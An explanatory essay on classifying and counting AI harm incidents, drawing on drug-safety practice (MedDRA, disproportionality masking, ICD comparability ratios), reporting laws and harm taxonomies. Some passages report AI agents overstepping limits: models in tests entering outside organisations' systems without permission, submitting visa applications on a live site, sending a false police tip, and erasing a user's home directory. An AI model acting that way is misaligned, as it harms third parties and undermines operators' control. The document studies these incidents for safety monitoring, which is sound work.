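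Reports about other vaccines can hide a warning sign for the Moderna COVID-19 vaccine. In the US vaccine database in October 2021, the proportional reporting ratio for heart inflammation after the Moderna vaccine was 1.2, well below the usual threshold of 2. When researchers removed reports about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which can cause the same problem, the ratio rose to about 5. It reached 8.1 when they also removed reports about smallpox vaccines.

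Severe masking is rare in large drug databases. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues studied nearly 50,000 pairs of drugs and reactions. In the main European database, other products masked about 60% of the pairs at least slightly, but only 0.003% to an important degree. Even so, removing the strongest masking product revealed 974 new statistical signals, some of them real. Many had probably been just below the threshold, where a small correction is enough to reveal them.

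This problem is likely to be worse in AI data because a few products have a very large share of the users. In a database with thousands of drugs, one product seldom dominates the background.

Removing the dominant product is an easy fix, but it can also weaken a real signal. If the notorious chatbot had 10,000 reports and none were about grief, removing it would lower the ratio for companion apps from 10 to 8. When researchers removed COVID-19 vaccine reports from the European calculations for 52 known signals, five masked signals crossed the threshold and one dropped below it. An analyst who tries enough removals will also find a signal by chance. It's safer to choose in advance which products to remove, and to publish the ratio with and without them.

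### Who fills the AI records

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both take their incidents mainly from news articles. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases contain only what someone has made public or volunteered, usually without enough detail to work out a cause. Companies have fuller records but little incentive to share them. Combining the two databases won't correct their shared bias, since an event that no journalist covered is probably missing from both. In the collection of incidents involving children, every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none through a child's own account.

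Reddit has first-hand accounts, but its users skew young. If older people grieve for AI companions differently, or don't post about it, Rowe and colleagues would have missed them. They also excluded comments and any post shorter than 50 words, so a post that said only "They deleted her and I can't stop crying" would not have made it into the data.

Company disclosures have a different bias. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

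In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed in its filings. Alphabet had not disclosed the type of risk behind another incident that month, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. The 67% also overstates disclosure, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies are even less open about particular events, and reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

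### What reporting laws capture

New legal duties could make companies report harms they would rather keep quiet. But the main duties in late 2026 have high reporting thresholds, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* and, for the US federal process, Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Main gaps |
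|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents" | Many harms that most people would call serious; no duty to publish or combine reports |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Smaller harms and most companies; no duty to publish |
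| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Developers who volunteer | Agents that override their operator's controls in training or testing, and near misses | Harm from agents that stay within their limits |

The federal process moved quickly. Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. A White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Three federal agencies separately published the voluntary practices in the table. The practices define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, even if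 no one outside the company is affected.

None of this would reliably capture the two cases in earlier sections. Retiring a companion model is a deliberate business decision, so no system has escaped control, and the distress is far from catastrophic. In the EU, the grief would probably count only if it seriously damaged someone's health. The coding agent erased a home directory on a customer's laptop, outside the training and testing that the federal practices cover. In the version where text on a web page tricked the agent, the practices also would not treat the deletion as primarily a control incident.

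High reporting thresholds make sense for a regulator that has few staff and wants to hear about disasters quickly. But they would have excluded the first reports about practolol, because the reactions didn't seem serious. A regulator that wants to discover new harms also needs a way to receive reports of mild ones.

Even when a company has a clear duty to report, it can report only the events it notices. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company didn't detect this until late September. The developer of an open model, which people download and run themselves, may never find out about such an event. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want everyone who deploys a model to have reporting duties, with criteria based on the model's autonomy, tools and setting rather than on the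 computing power used to train it. They also warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. A frank report can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to an engineer.

### Asking a defined group of users

Active surveillance avoids several of these problems. Researchers choose a group of users and ask all of them the same questions at set times, instead of waiting for reports. Suppose they survey 2,000 users of a companion app a month after an update. If 60 describe lasting grief and only three of those had complained anywhere, researchers learn two things they couldn't learn from any number of Reddit posts: the harm affects 3% of users, and 95% of cases went unreported.

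*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared spontaneous reports of drug reactions with a study that followed patients in hospital emergency departments. Both often implicated drugs with a narrow margin between an effective and a toxic dose, such as cancer drugs and blood thinners, but the spontaneous reports also often involved drugs that were new or in the news.

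Surveys are slow and expensive, and a survey of 2,000 people will usually miss a harm that affects one in 100,000. A survey of current users also misses people who have left the product, who may have been hurt most, so researchers should recruit participants before a planned product change and follow all of them, including those who leave. Spontaneous reports remain the better source for rare disasters. For common, slow harms such as dependency, a modest survey would probably be more informative than another thousand news stories.

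### When a dataset copies the counts

Copying the category proportions of an incident database into a safety dataset also copies the database's biases, even though the method looks objective. Suppose 40% of recorded incidents involve deepfake fraud and 0.4% involve dependency. A test set of 10,000 prompts would then contain 4,000 on fraud and 40 on dependency.

If a filter misses 20% of the fraud prompts and 20% of the dependency prompts, the team would know its miss rate to within about one percentage point for fraud, but only to within about 12 points for dependency. Even if the filter missed half of the dependency prompts, its overall score would fall by 0.2 points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

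Training on the same proportions could make the bias worse over time. A filter trained on few examples of dependency will probably detect it poorly, so fewer cases will appear in the company's logs, and the next dataset will contain even fewer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly points out that figures from OpenAI and Anthropic depend on how much each company invests in detection.

Switching to another source would only change the distortion. Quotas based on the Reddit data would fill the dataset with routine frustration.

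Reports are more useful for showing that a harm exists and how people describe it. The number of examples in each category should depend on how precisely the team needs to measure that category. With 400 prompts per category, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a 12-category test needs 4,800 prompts, plus more for the most severe harms. If the team wants one overall score, it can weight the categories by severity and by the best available estimate of how many people each harm affects, and publish the weights. For rare categories, this takes more work than matching the number of reports, because someone has to write prompts with few real cases to learn from.

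## Deciding when a new harm gets its own category

A team that has found a new harm must decide whether to give it a category. The number of reports is a poor guide, because publicity and under-reporting distort the counts of some harms far more than others. A better case for a new category has four premises:

1. The harm differs from every harm that already has a category.
2. Coders can recognise it from what a typical report contains.
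3. The labels they would otherwise choose give a false picture of it.
4. Someone would act differently if the harm had its own label.

A harm that meets all four should get its own category. But each premise is open to a serious objection, and some of the objections change how a team should apply that premise.

### Objections to the premises

Almost any two harms differ in some way, so the first premise alone would give nearly every harm its own category. Grief over a retired chatbot differs from grief over one that an update has changed, but few people would want two categories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* reports that the security specialists who revised the OWASP list of risks for language-model software in 2026 merged four narrow risks into broader ones and counted the incidents under the broader risks. A difference justifies a category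 only if it matters to someone who uses the data, so the first premise depends on the fourth.

The second premise favours harms that can be identified from plain facts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports from chatbot users and people close to them. Agreement on the codes was 100% for death by suicide but only 76.8% for loss of insight, which roughly means that someone can no longer question their own delusion. Yet loss of insight may be the more useful code for prevention, because it appears while others can still help the person.

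A category is of little use if coders can't recognise it. In the OWASP analysis, people checked labels that language models had assigned. The labels were right 93% of the time for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. They were right only 13% of the time for "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", a narrow class of attacks on the numerical indexes that AI software searches. According to the analysis, the gap comes from how clearly each definition separates a risk from similar ones. A maintainer should therefore try improving the definition first, and reject the category only if that fails.

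A misleading label doesn't always call for a new category either. The maintainer could reword the old definition or build a saved search, which would change past counts less. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask how to keep categories meaningful without revising them so often that years can't be compared. They also point out that in an unrevised taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". A saved search wouldn't help there, because it can combine categories but can't split one.

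The fourth premise is the hardest to judge because it requires predicting what people would do with a count they have never seen. Two medical terminology organisations have written a rule for a similar problem. SNOMED International's *Criteria for accepting requests for additions or changes* (2021) covers the tables that link MedDRA to SNOMED CT. Anyone who requests an addition must already use the tables or plan to within a year, and must describe a real rather than theoretical use.

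That rule keeps out categories that are merely interesting, but it also favours organisations that already have a system ready to use the data. A bereaved family has no such system, although a court or a researcher might need the record years later. Under a less strict version, the proposer would only have to name one decision the category could change. For companion grief, that decision could be how much notice a company gives before it retires a model.

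### Severe harms and the wait for more cases

None of the four premises involves frequency. Maintainers may want to require a minimum number of cases so they don't have to define a category for every oddity, but that rule is dangerous for a severe harm because it delays the category until enough cases accumulate.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have had internet access. It reported unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). That is about one organisation for every 47,000 runs. A method that builds categories from the most common events would leave this harm out, no matter how many runs it processed.

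The threshold for adding a category should depend on the harm's severity. One credible case is enough for a harm that kills people or can't be undone, while a mild harm can wait until more cases appear. Acting early on serious harms makes sense because a missing category can delay the response, while an unused one takes only a definition, some test prompts and a little of the coders' attention.

But this argument has no limit, because people can imagine any number of disasters. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that imagined future catastrophes dominate the discussion of AI risk at the expense of what AI is doing to people now. Before adding a category, a team could require a real case, a demonstration in a test, or a specific mechanism that outside experts find credible. This rule would still allow a category for help with biological weapons before anyone has been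 hurt, but not one based only on a general fear.

### How MedDRA handles proposals

Any MedDRA user can propose a new term or a change to an existing one through an online form. Medical officers at the MSSO, which maintains MedDRA, work with an international panel to check that each request is medically accurate and follows MedDRA's rules. According to O'Hare and colleagues, who work for the MSSO, companies pay for subscriptions scaled to their annual turnover, while regulators, academics and healthcare providers pay nothing.

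The MSSO approves most requests. ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports that it approved 871 of 1,083 requests (80%) for that version, turned down 210 and postponed two. For version 29.0, released in March 2026, it approved 1,042 of 1,380 (76%), according to RegIntelHub's newsletter *E2B(R3), DSUR (China), Pakistan RMP, MedDRA 29.0, IMDRF AE, Oman LSR*.

Many approved changes don't create a category, so these rates don't mean that four out of five newly discovered harms get one. Version 25.1 added a net 577 entry terms but only 180 preferred terms, an increase of 0.7%. Another 202 approved changes concerned the contents of saved searches. The MSSO added no groups above the preferred terms, because that kind of release allows changes only at the two lowest levels. Version 29.0 allowed changes at the upper levels too, but added only one high level term and no system organ class.

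MedDRA therefore adds new wordings easily but rarely adds new branches. Extending it to a whole new subject also requires consulting its Management Committee, according to MedDRA MSSO. An AI team could copy this arrangement by letting one reviewer approve "they lobotomised my companion" as an entry term for grief, having a panel apply the four premises to each proposed category, and changing the top level only at a planned revision.

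The MSSO is open about the requests it refuses, a practice that would be even easier to copy. Users can look up every request it has considered since version 5.1, and the download for each version explains which requests succeeded and which failed. Someone whose proposal fails can see why and try again with better evidence.

The IMDRF, which maintains the separate lists for medical devices, takes proposals from authorities and organisations but not from individuals. MedDRA takes them from users, but a "user" is normally someone whose employer has a subscription. Under either system, a patient who thinks a term is missing will usually need a doctor, a regulator or a company to propose it.

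### Three additions to MIT's list

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds three harm types to Hoffmann and Frase's ten but gives no reasons, so the argument for adding them has to come from the premises.

Psychological harm has the strongest case for its own category. Without that category, a user's breakdown would either go unrecorded or be recorded as some other harm. Psychological harm also calls for different help than financial loss does.

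Child sexual exploitation is less distinct, since many cases would already fit under detrimental content or violations of rights. But those labels would count sexual images of a child together with insulting chatbot replies, even though different people must respond to each. The fourth premise is almost enough on its own to justify this category.

Epistemic harm is the one doubtful category, because coders rate one incident at a time and a single false news story rarely does measurable damage to what a population believes. Coders can recognise that a story was false, but to use this category they must also judge how much it damaged people's knowledge, which the incident report may not show. It might be better to measure this harm with a periodic survey of public beliefs and use a simpler incident category for false content.

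MIT could add harm types freely because a language model does the rating. When people do the rating, they must either reread old cases for each new harm type or leave those cases unrated for it.

### Emotional reliance at OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the main concern is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week, the same as its estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A few users showed signs of both, but the problems differ enough to need different replies.

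Recognizing the harm was harder. More than 170 clinicians helped, and those who rated the model's replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. OpenAI went ahead anyway, which seems right for a problem that affects so many people, provided it keeps refining the definition.

The test scores are good evidence for the third premise. Each score is the share of replies that a language model judged acceptable under OpenAI's policies. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.874 on conversations about self-harm intent but only 0.507 on emotional reliance. The self-harm score alone would have been a badly misleading guide to how the model treated vulnerable users. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for both tests, so neither score describes ordinary use.

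The new category also changed what OpenAI did. The company trained a model on the behaviour it wanted, and the updated model scored 0.976 in October. OpenAI then included the test in its safety review of the next release, GPT-5.1. OpenAI's November figures showed that the default model's score had fallen from 0.986 to 0.945, while the score for self-harm intent had risen from 0.893 to 0.909. Without a separate category, the company could easily have missed the decline.

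The October model scores 0.976 in one document and 0.986 in the other, and the August model scores 0.507 in one and 0.688 in the other. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, so only scores from the same document are comparable.

### Models under test that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) counts 22 incidents in which agents escaped control or researchers studied that behaviour. Only one happened in deployment. The rest came from evaluations (12), internal tests (6), and training or evaluation setups that touched public services (3). In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an effect outside the limits its operators had set.

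*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares its fields with those of the OECD's monitor, the AIAAIC repository and MIT's tracker. All three record harm, but none has an explicit field for how an agent failed.

The obvious labels for Anthropic's four incidents, "cyberattack" and "rogue AI", would mislead. The first suggests that a person meant to do damage, and the second puts all the blame on the model. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes how the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Their instructions also didn't list which systems they were allowed to attack. The model mattered too, since newer models acted harmfully much less often when researchers repeated the tests. A good category would name the action and record the cause on a separate axis.

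Even with full transcripts, Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four incidents, which a later review found. That is a reason to write down what counts as an outside system and what counts as permission.

The fourth premise is easy to satisfy here. Whoever runs the tests can check the network before the next one, the developer can train the model to stop when a target looks real, and the outside organisation can look for damage.

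There are strong reasons to record this harm separately, but it doesn't need a category called "escape during testing". In a taxonomy with separate axes, the maintainer could add "entered an outside system without permission" as an action and "during a test" as a setting. An analyst could then count the action across both tests and products, which matters because a behaviour that first appears in tests may later appear in products.

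### Why the commonest complaint may not need a category

User frustration was the most common label in the Reddit study, so it would be the first to get its own category if frequency were the criterion.

Frustration easily meets the second premise, since it is simple to recognise. It does badly on the first because, as Rowe and colleagues point out, users who describe some other harm are often frustrated as well. Frustration is therefore more like severity, which many kinds of harm can have, than a separate kind of harm.

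The answer on the fourth premise depends on who will use the category. Rowe and colleagues consider many of these complaints a lower priority for policymakers, but a company's support desk could use the category every day. It belongs in the company's own list and can stay out of a shared taxonomy, as long as coders first check each complaint for a more specific harm. For example, a driver who writes that a pay algorithm is "frustrating" may be reporting lost wages.

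### Whose losses get a name

Domino and Weedon argue that what companies present as objective risk results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. In their view, taxonomies are not neutral, because the institutions that build them have incentives. A list that focuses on AI systems steers people towards technical safeguards and away from questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

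The companion case supports them. OpenAI's emotional reliance category covers unhealthy attachment to the model, and a reply passes if it steers the user towards other people. The users who grieved for GPT-4o complained instead that the company had taken something from them. A model could score perfectly on emotional reliance and its retirement could still harm users. Both harms are real, but OpenAI named the one it could fix by training the model. Naming the other would have limited its freedom to withdraw products.

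Gig workers are another example. Complaints about algorithms that set pay for delivery drivers and data labellers formed the largest subcategory of algorithmic bias in the Reddit data, but MIT's expert list of 24 AI risks has no category for these complaints. Researchers at Google, which sells AI products, named both this harm and companion grief, so a company's incentives don't always decide which harms it names.

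Drug safety hasn't solved this problem. *Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) lists the ICH parties, the British and Canadian regulators, and the World Health Organization (as an observer) on MedDRA's Management Committee, but no patient organisation. OpenAI similarly had clinicians review its definitions, while users appear in its account mainly as people to study.

The critics are right that someone chooses which harms get a category, but that doesn't help a maintainer decide which proposals to refuse. Including the people harmed in the decision wouldn't settle this either, because they disagree. Even the users who missed GPT-4o disagreed about what they had lost. A more modest reform would let anyone propose a category without a subscription, put some affected users on the review panel, and publish the reasons for every refusal. The panel would still choose, but people outside it could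 see its choices and object to them.

### Why no AI taxonomy has MedDRA's authority

MedDRA's authority comes mainly from regulators. Many of them, including the American and European agencies, require companies to use it in their reports. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for it and to request improvements to its vocabulary. An older RAPS article, *ICH expands MedDRA's uptake globally*, reported more than 5,000 subscribers in 103 countries.

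AI harm taxonomies have several maintainers and no such requirement. The AI Incident Database hosts Hoffmann and Frase's taxonomy, MIT's taxonomies, and one that classifies a system's goals, methods and technical failures. The database's founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. MLCommons maintains a list for its benchmark, and MIT's researchers maintain one for the tracker.

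The funding for this work is much less clear. MIT's harm taxonomy page lists Arcola AI as the company that built and runs the rating software, but lists no funder. A maintainer without a steady income will struggle to employ reviewers to answer a thousand requests per version.

OWASP has one of the more formal procedures. For its 2026 list, about 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks, and the final ranking weighted their vote at 0.75 and incident data at 0.25. The vote and the incident data agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.20. Six new candidates did not make the published list. Twenty-nine people is a small group to base a standard on when others use it to decide what to defend against. A top ten also works better as a ranking than as a taxonomy, because a new risk can enter only if an old one leaves or merges with another.

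The reporting laws in the EU, California and New York don't provide a common list either, and none of them defines an AI incident in general. California's definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the incidents in which models entered outside systems would not qualify on that ground.

Sidhu and colleagues consider having several taxonomies less of a problem than having several legal definitions, because taxonomies can answer different questions about the same event. That is reasonable for classifying causes, where engineers and lawyers need different detail, but less convincing for classifying effects on people, where separate lists mostly make it harder to add up the cases.

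A regulator might not need a new list for effects on health. MedDRA already covers psychiatric symptoms and device malfunctions, and its scope can extend to other products that at least one region regulates, such as food and cosmetics. A regulator could require companies to code a chatbot user's insomnia or suicide attempt in MedDRA and to use a separate AI list for what the system did. This approach would leave out harms to society, lost files and lost wages, because MedDRA describes medical effects on individual patients. But at least one part of the AI record would then have a maintainer with funding, reviewers and a published procedure for rejecting proposed terms.

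## Revising categories without losing old data

After reviewers approve a change to a taxonomy, its maintainers have to make the change without spoiling the records that people have already coded. MedDRA's maintainers do this twice a year, for companies and regulators whose records go back decades. Their methods are mostly simple, and an AI team could copy nearly all of them. The harder problem is that a new version can make a harm appear to become more or less common when only the taxonomy has changed.

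### Codes that carry no meaning

Every MedDRA term has an eight-digit code that contains no information about the term's meaning or place in the hierarchy. According to MedDRA MSSO, the codes began at 10000001, and each new term gets the next number. If the maintainers move a disease to a different class, its code stays the same and old records still point to the right term.

*Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) lists meaningless identifiers among 12 requirements for a medical vocabulary. The alternative is a code that shows where a term belongs, so 1000 might be a broad group, 1200 a subgroup and 1280 a disease within it. Such codes are easy to read, but they allow only ten entries at each level. A disease that moves to another group needs a new code, and a disease that belongs to two groups, like hepatitis B, can't have one code that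 shows both.

Cimino also requires that a concept's meaning never change, although its name may. When a vocabulary adds a second kind of pacemaker, its maintainers can rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker", since that is what the old term always meant. But they can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because a patient who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may have had something other than hepatitis C.

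An AI team could easily make the hepatitis mistake. Suppose it finds that most of the reports in its category "dependency on an AI companion" describe grief. If the team renamed the category "companion grief", every report of actual dependency would be mislabeled as grief. The team should instead create a new category with a new code and move the grief reports into it.

MedDRA's maintainers usually don't reuse a code, but they may keep the same code when they rename a term, for instance to correct a misspelling. This does no harm as long as the concept stays the same.

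### Retired terms and the drift of "other"

Cimino also argues against deleting old concepts, even when nobody should use them for new records. MedDRA keeps many such terms. In version 25.1, 9,304 of its 85,668 entry terms (11%) were non-current, according to ICH.

Companies can still move old cases to current terms. Veeva's software, which drug companies use to manage safety reports, can recode non-current terms in up to 20,000 cases at once. It leaves the reporter's own words unchanged, so anyone who doubts a new code can check it against the original. Other decisions may also depend on a code. For example, the software recalculates whether each reaction counts as "expected", meaning that the product information already mentions it.

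Residual categories such as "other" can change meaning when a new category is added. Cimino wants to ban terms marked "not elsewhere classified", because their meaning depends on every other term in the vocabulary. In 2025, an "other" category for AI harms might have included companion grief. Once grief has its own category, "other" covers less, even if nobody has changed its definition. The number of harms labelled "other" may then fall only because the taxonomy has improved.

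MedDRA doesn't follow Cimino here, and an AI incident database probably can't either, because new types of harm keep appearing. The safer rule is never to chart the size of a residual category across versions.

### Small releases, large releases and the list of changes

Small MedDRA releases change only the two lowest levels of the hierarchy, so a company that installs one can keep the layout of its summary tables. This makes a six-monthly release cycle easier to manage.

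Small releases can still change the counts. The maintainers may promote an entry term to a preferred term, or demote a preferred term to an entry term under another. Suppose an AI taxonomy has 100 reports under "companion grief", and 30 of them have the entry term "grief after an account ban". If the maintainers promote that entry term, the count for "companion grief" falls to 70.

A program can correct this by recalculating all the old counts using the new links, but only if the database stores the entry term. If it stores only the preferred term, someone would have to reread the 100 reports.

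Revisions also change saved searches. Version 29.0 included 255 changes to preferred terms that affected existing searches, according to RegIntelHub. Two analysts who run a search of the same name a year apart may therefore retrieve different cases from the same data, so each should report the version used.

Changes to the upper levels need more consultation, and the maintainers don't always get them right. A presentation published by EMA describes how version 18.0, in March 2015, rearranged the terms for medication errors, misuse and overdoses. The new arrangement forced users to distinguish errors from other problems with how people use a product, but some of the terms didn't specify whether anyone had made an error. For example, "Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age" may describe a mistake or a doctor's deliberate decision. The maintainers drew up a new hierarchy, discussed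 it with two expert groups, and asked all users for comments from July to September 2016. Most comments were favourable.

An AI team that separates "misuse" from "malfunction" at the top of its taxonomy is likely to have the same trouble, because many reports don't show what the user intended. It would be less disruptive to find this out through a consultation than after a release.

Every MedDRA download includes a report of the changes since the previous version. Subscribers can also use an online tool that compares any two versions, which helps those who have skipped a few. Between releases, the maintainers publish approved changes every week, so users can prepare. IMDRF, which revises its terms for medical devices once a year, publishes a log of the comments it received and its decisions.

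These lists meet Cimino's requirement that a vocabulary "evolve gracefully", meaning that its maintainers explain what they change and why. Cimino's good reasons for a change include adding a concept, refining one and removing an ambiguity. The bad reasons include reusing a code and renaming a concept so heavily that its meaning changes.

Users still have work to do after each release. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007), updated in March 2026, asks organisations that exchange reports to agree on the exact date they will switch. Researchers have to convert older data themselves. In *An Updated Comprehensive Pharmacovigilance Study of Drug-Induced Breast Cancer*, the researchers had to update the terms in the US database to version 27.0 before they could analyse them.

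A crosswalk, the table that maps old categories to new ones, also needs maintenance. The first release of MedDRA included codes that linked its terms to similar terms in older lists, such as COSTART and WHO-ART. Nobody updated those links, and the maintainers removed them in version 15.0, after most organisations had converted their data. A team that publishes a crosswalk should therefore name someone to maintain it or state when it will expire.

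### An emergency release for COVID-19

A six-month release cycle is too slow for a pandemic, so the maintainers added the 68 COVID-19 terms to version 23.0 in a special release in April 2020 instead of waiting until September. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the terms covered diagnosis, treatment and exposure to the virus, and the release also created a new high level term, "Coronavirus infections". More than 1,100 people attended two online briefings about the changes.

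In September, version 23.1 added the saved search for COVID-19 and more than 60 further terms. Later versions added terms for long COVID and for infection before birth. By 2022 the changes were much finer. For example, version 25.1 added the entry term "COVID-19 rebound", which leads to the preferred term "COVID-19".

This order makes sense. Coders needed terms at once because every report they coded without one would need correcting later. Analysts could wait for the search because they can apply a new search to existing records.

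Getting people to use the new terms was the difficult part. Regulators in different regions had their own timetables and approval procedures, and some were less ready than others to install an unscheduled release. O'Hare and colleagues say this sometimes delayed uptake by national authorities and users, but they give no figures for the delays. They also found it hard to reach people in regions with poor access to the usual channels, and they recommend using services such as WhatsApp and WeChat next time. Younus and van Hunsel (2026), in *Pandemic preparedness in vaccine safety and regulation*, call coordination across regions "a meaningful constraint" on adoption, but they are summarising the article by O'Hare and colleagues.

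Installing new terms at different times can distort the data as well as delay it. If one country installs them in April and another in July, a search for them in May will find cases only in the first country. An analyst might conclude that the second had no such cases. Each record should therefore include the version the coder used, so that analysts can tell a count of zero from a category that wasn't available yet.

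The same could happen with AI incidents. If a new kind of agent failure appeared, the maintainer of a shared list could add a category within a week, but companies that build the list into their software might take months to install the update. An emergency release therefore needs a plan for adoption as much as good definitions.

### How a revision can fake a trend

The best evidence on this problem comes from statistics on causes of death, which countries code using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). When the United States moved from the ninth version to the tenth in 1999, the number of categories rose from about 5,000 to about 8,000, and the rules changed for choosing a single underlying cause when a death certificate lists several.

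Pneumonia often follows another illness. Under the new rules, coders treated it as a consequence of many more conditions, so they chose it as the underlying cause of death less often. As a result, recorded deaths from pneumonia dropped sharply between 1998 and 1999 for no medical reason.

To measure such effects, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used a large sample of American death certificates from 1996 that coders had classified under both versions. This is called double coding or bridge coding. For each cause of death, they calculated a comparability ratio:

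$$CR = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under the new version}}{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under the old version}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the revision had no net effect. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6974, the lowest in a table from CDC's *Comparability Ratio*, so the revision alone removed about 30% of those deaths from the category. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* lists a ratio of 1.19 for septicemia, or blood poisoning. Wisconsin had 317 septicemia deaths in 1998, equivalent to about 377 under the new version. A count of 377 in 1999 would therefore mean no change, although it would look like a 19% rise.

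Suppose an AI safety team's self-harm category includes disordered eating, and the team decides to give disordered eating its own category. The team codes a sample of records under both the old and new rules. The old rules put 100 of the records under self-harm and the new rules put 80 there, so the ratio of new to old is 0.8. The team counted 500 reports of self-harm in the year before the change and 400 in the year after. Multiplying 500 by 0.8 gives 400, so there is no sign of a real decline.

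The sample is small, however. If the new rules removed 20 of the 100 records and added none, the ratio has a margin of error of about 0.08. The 500 old reports would then be equivalent to anywhere from 360 to 440 new ones, and the true change could be anywhere from a 9% fall to an 11% rise. A sample with 400 self-harm records would halve that uncertainty.

### What a single ratio can hide

A ratio for the whole population may be wrong for part of it. CDC warns against applying its ratios to separate age groups, races or sexes, because each has a different mix of causes. Suppose half of the 100 self-harm records in the invented case concern teenagers and half concern adults, and that 15 of the teenagers' records and 5 of the adults' are about eating. The ratio is then 0.7 for teenagers and 0.9 for adults. Using 0.8 for both would make self-harm records falsely appear to fall among teenagers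 and rise among adults.

The mix can also change over time when the coding rules change, and this can matter as much as a change in the list of categories. Harteloh (2025), in *COVID-19 as cause of death*, double-coded all 51,288 Dutch death certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19 and didn't involve an external cause such as an accident. In April 2020, the World Health Organization had told countries to attribute to COVID-19 nearly all deaths where it was part of the chain of events. Under that rule, COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 94% of cases. For the same certificates, the share was 76% if coders counted only deaths where COVID-19 started the chain, and 49% if they also gave priority to other serious illnesses, such as dementia.

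Over those three years, the share of certificates that listed COVID-19 only as a contributing condition rose from 4.7% to 16.4%, so a ratio from 2020 would probably have been wrong by 2022.

Because the ratio compares totals, it also misses records that move in opposite directions. If 30 records leave a category and 30 others enter it, the ratio is 1, although nearly a third of the category's contents have changed. Harteloh therefore also reports the share of certificates that got the same result under both sets of rules, which was only 55%. Nearly all the changes in that case went one way, with some 22,980 deaths counted as COVID-19 only under the special instruction and 111 only under the strictest ordinary rules. An AI team should publish both the ratio and the share of unchanged results, because people who train a filter on the records need to know how many labels changed.

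The choice of sample matters too. Italy and Canada left some records out of their double coding. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* points out that these were probably the hardest to code, so leaving them out could bias the ratios. An AI team might be tempted to skip its confusing reports in the same way, even though a new definition is most likely to change how those reports are categorized.

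*Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* (Rey, Aouba and colleagues, 2011) reports that most European countries never double-coded their records for a change of version, because it takes too much time and money. Borrowing another country's ratios doesn't work well, since coders in each country interpret the rules differently. Rey and colleagues instead looked for sudden jumps in the death rates. Their program fits one line to the years before a given date and another to the years after it, then flags the date if the gap between the lines is much larger than the usual scatter.

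One study found 49 jumps in 13 causes of death across six countries between 1970 and 2005. The national statistics offices responded about 44 of them and confirmed that 42 came from changes in how they produced the data. In Sweden, the recorded death rate from rheumatic heart disease fell by 92% in 1982 and rose fifteenfold in 1987, both times because of coding. Several jumps in East Germany around reunification came from replacing the entire coding staff.

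This method works poorly on AI incident data. Death rates normally change slowly, so a sudden jump suggests a coding change. Reports of AI harm can jump for real reasons, as posts about companion grief did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and a program that removed every jump would have removed that one. The method also missed some small coding changes in the death data, including one that had raised recorded Swedish deaths from Hodgkin's disease by 13%.

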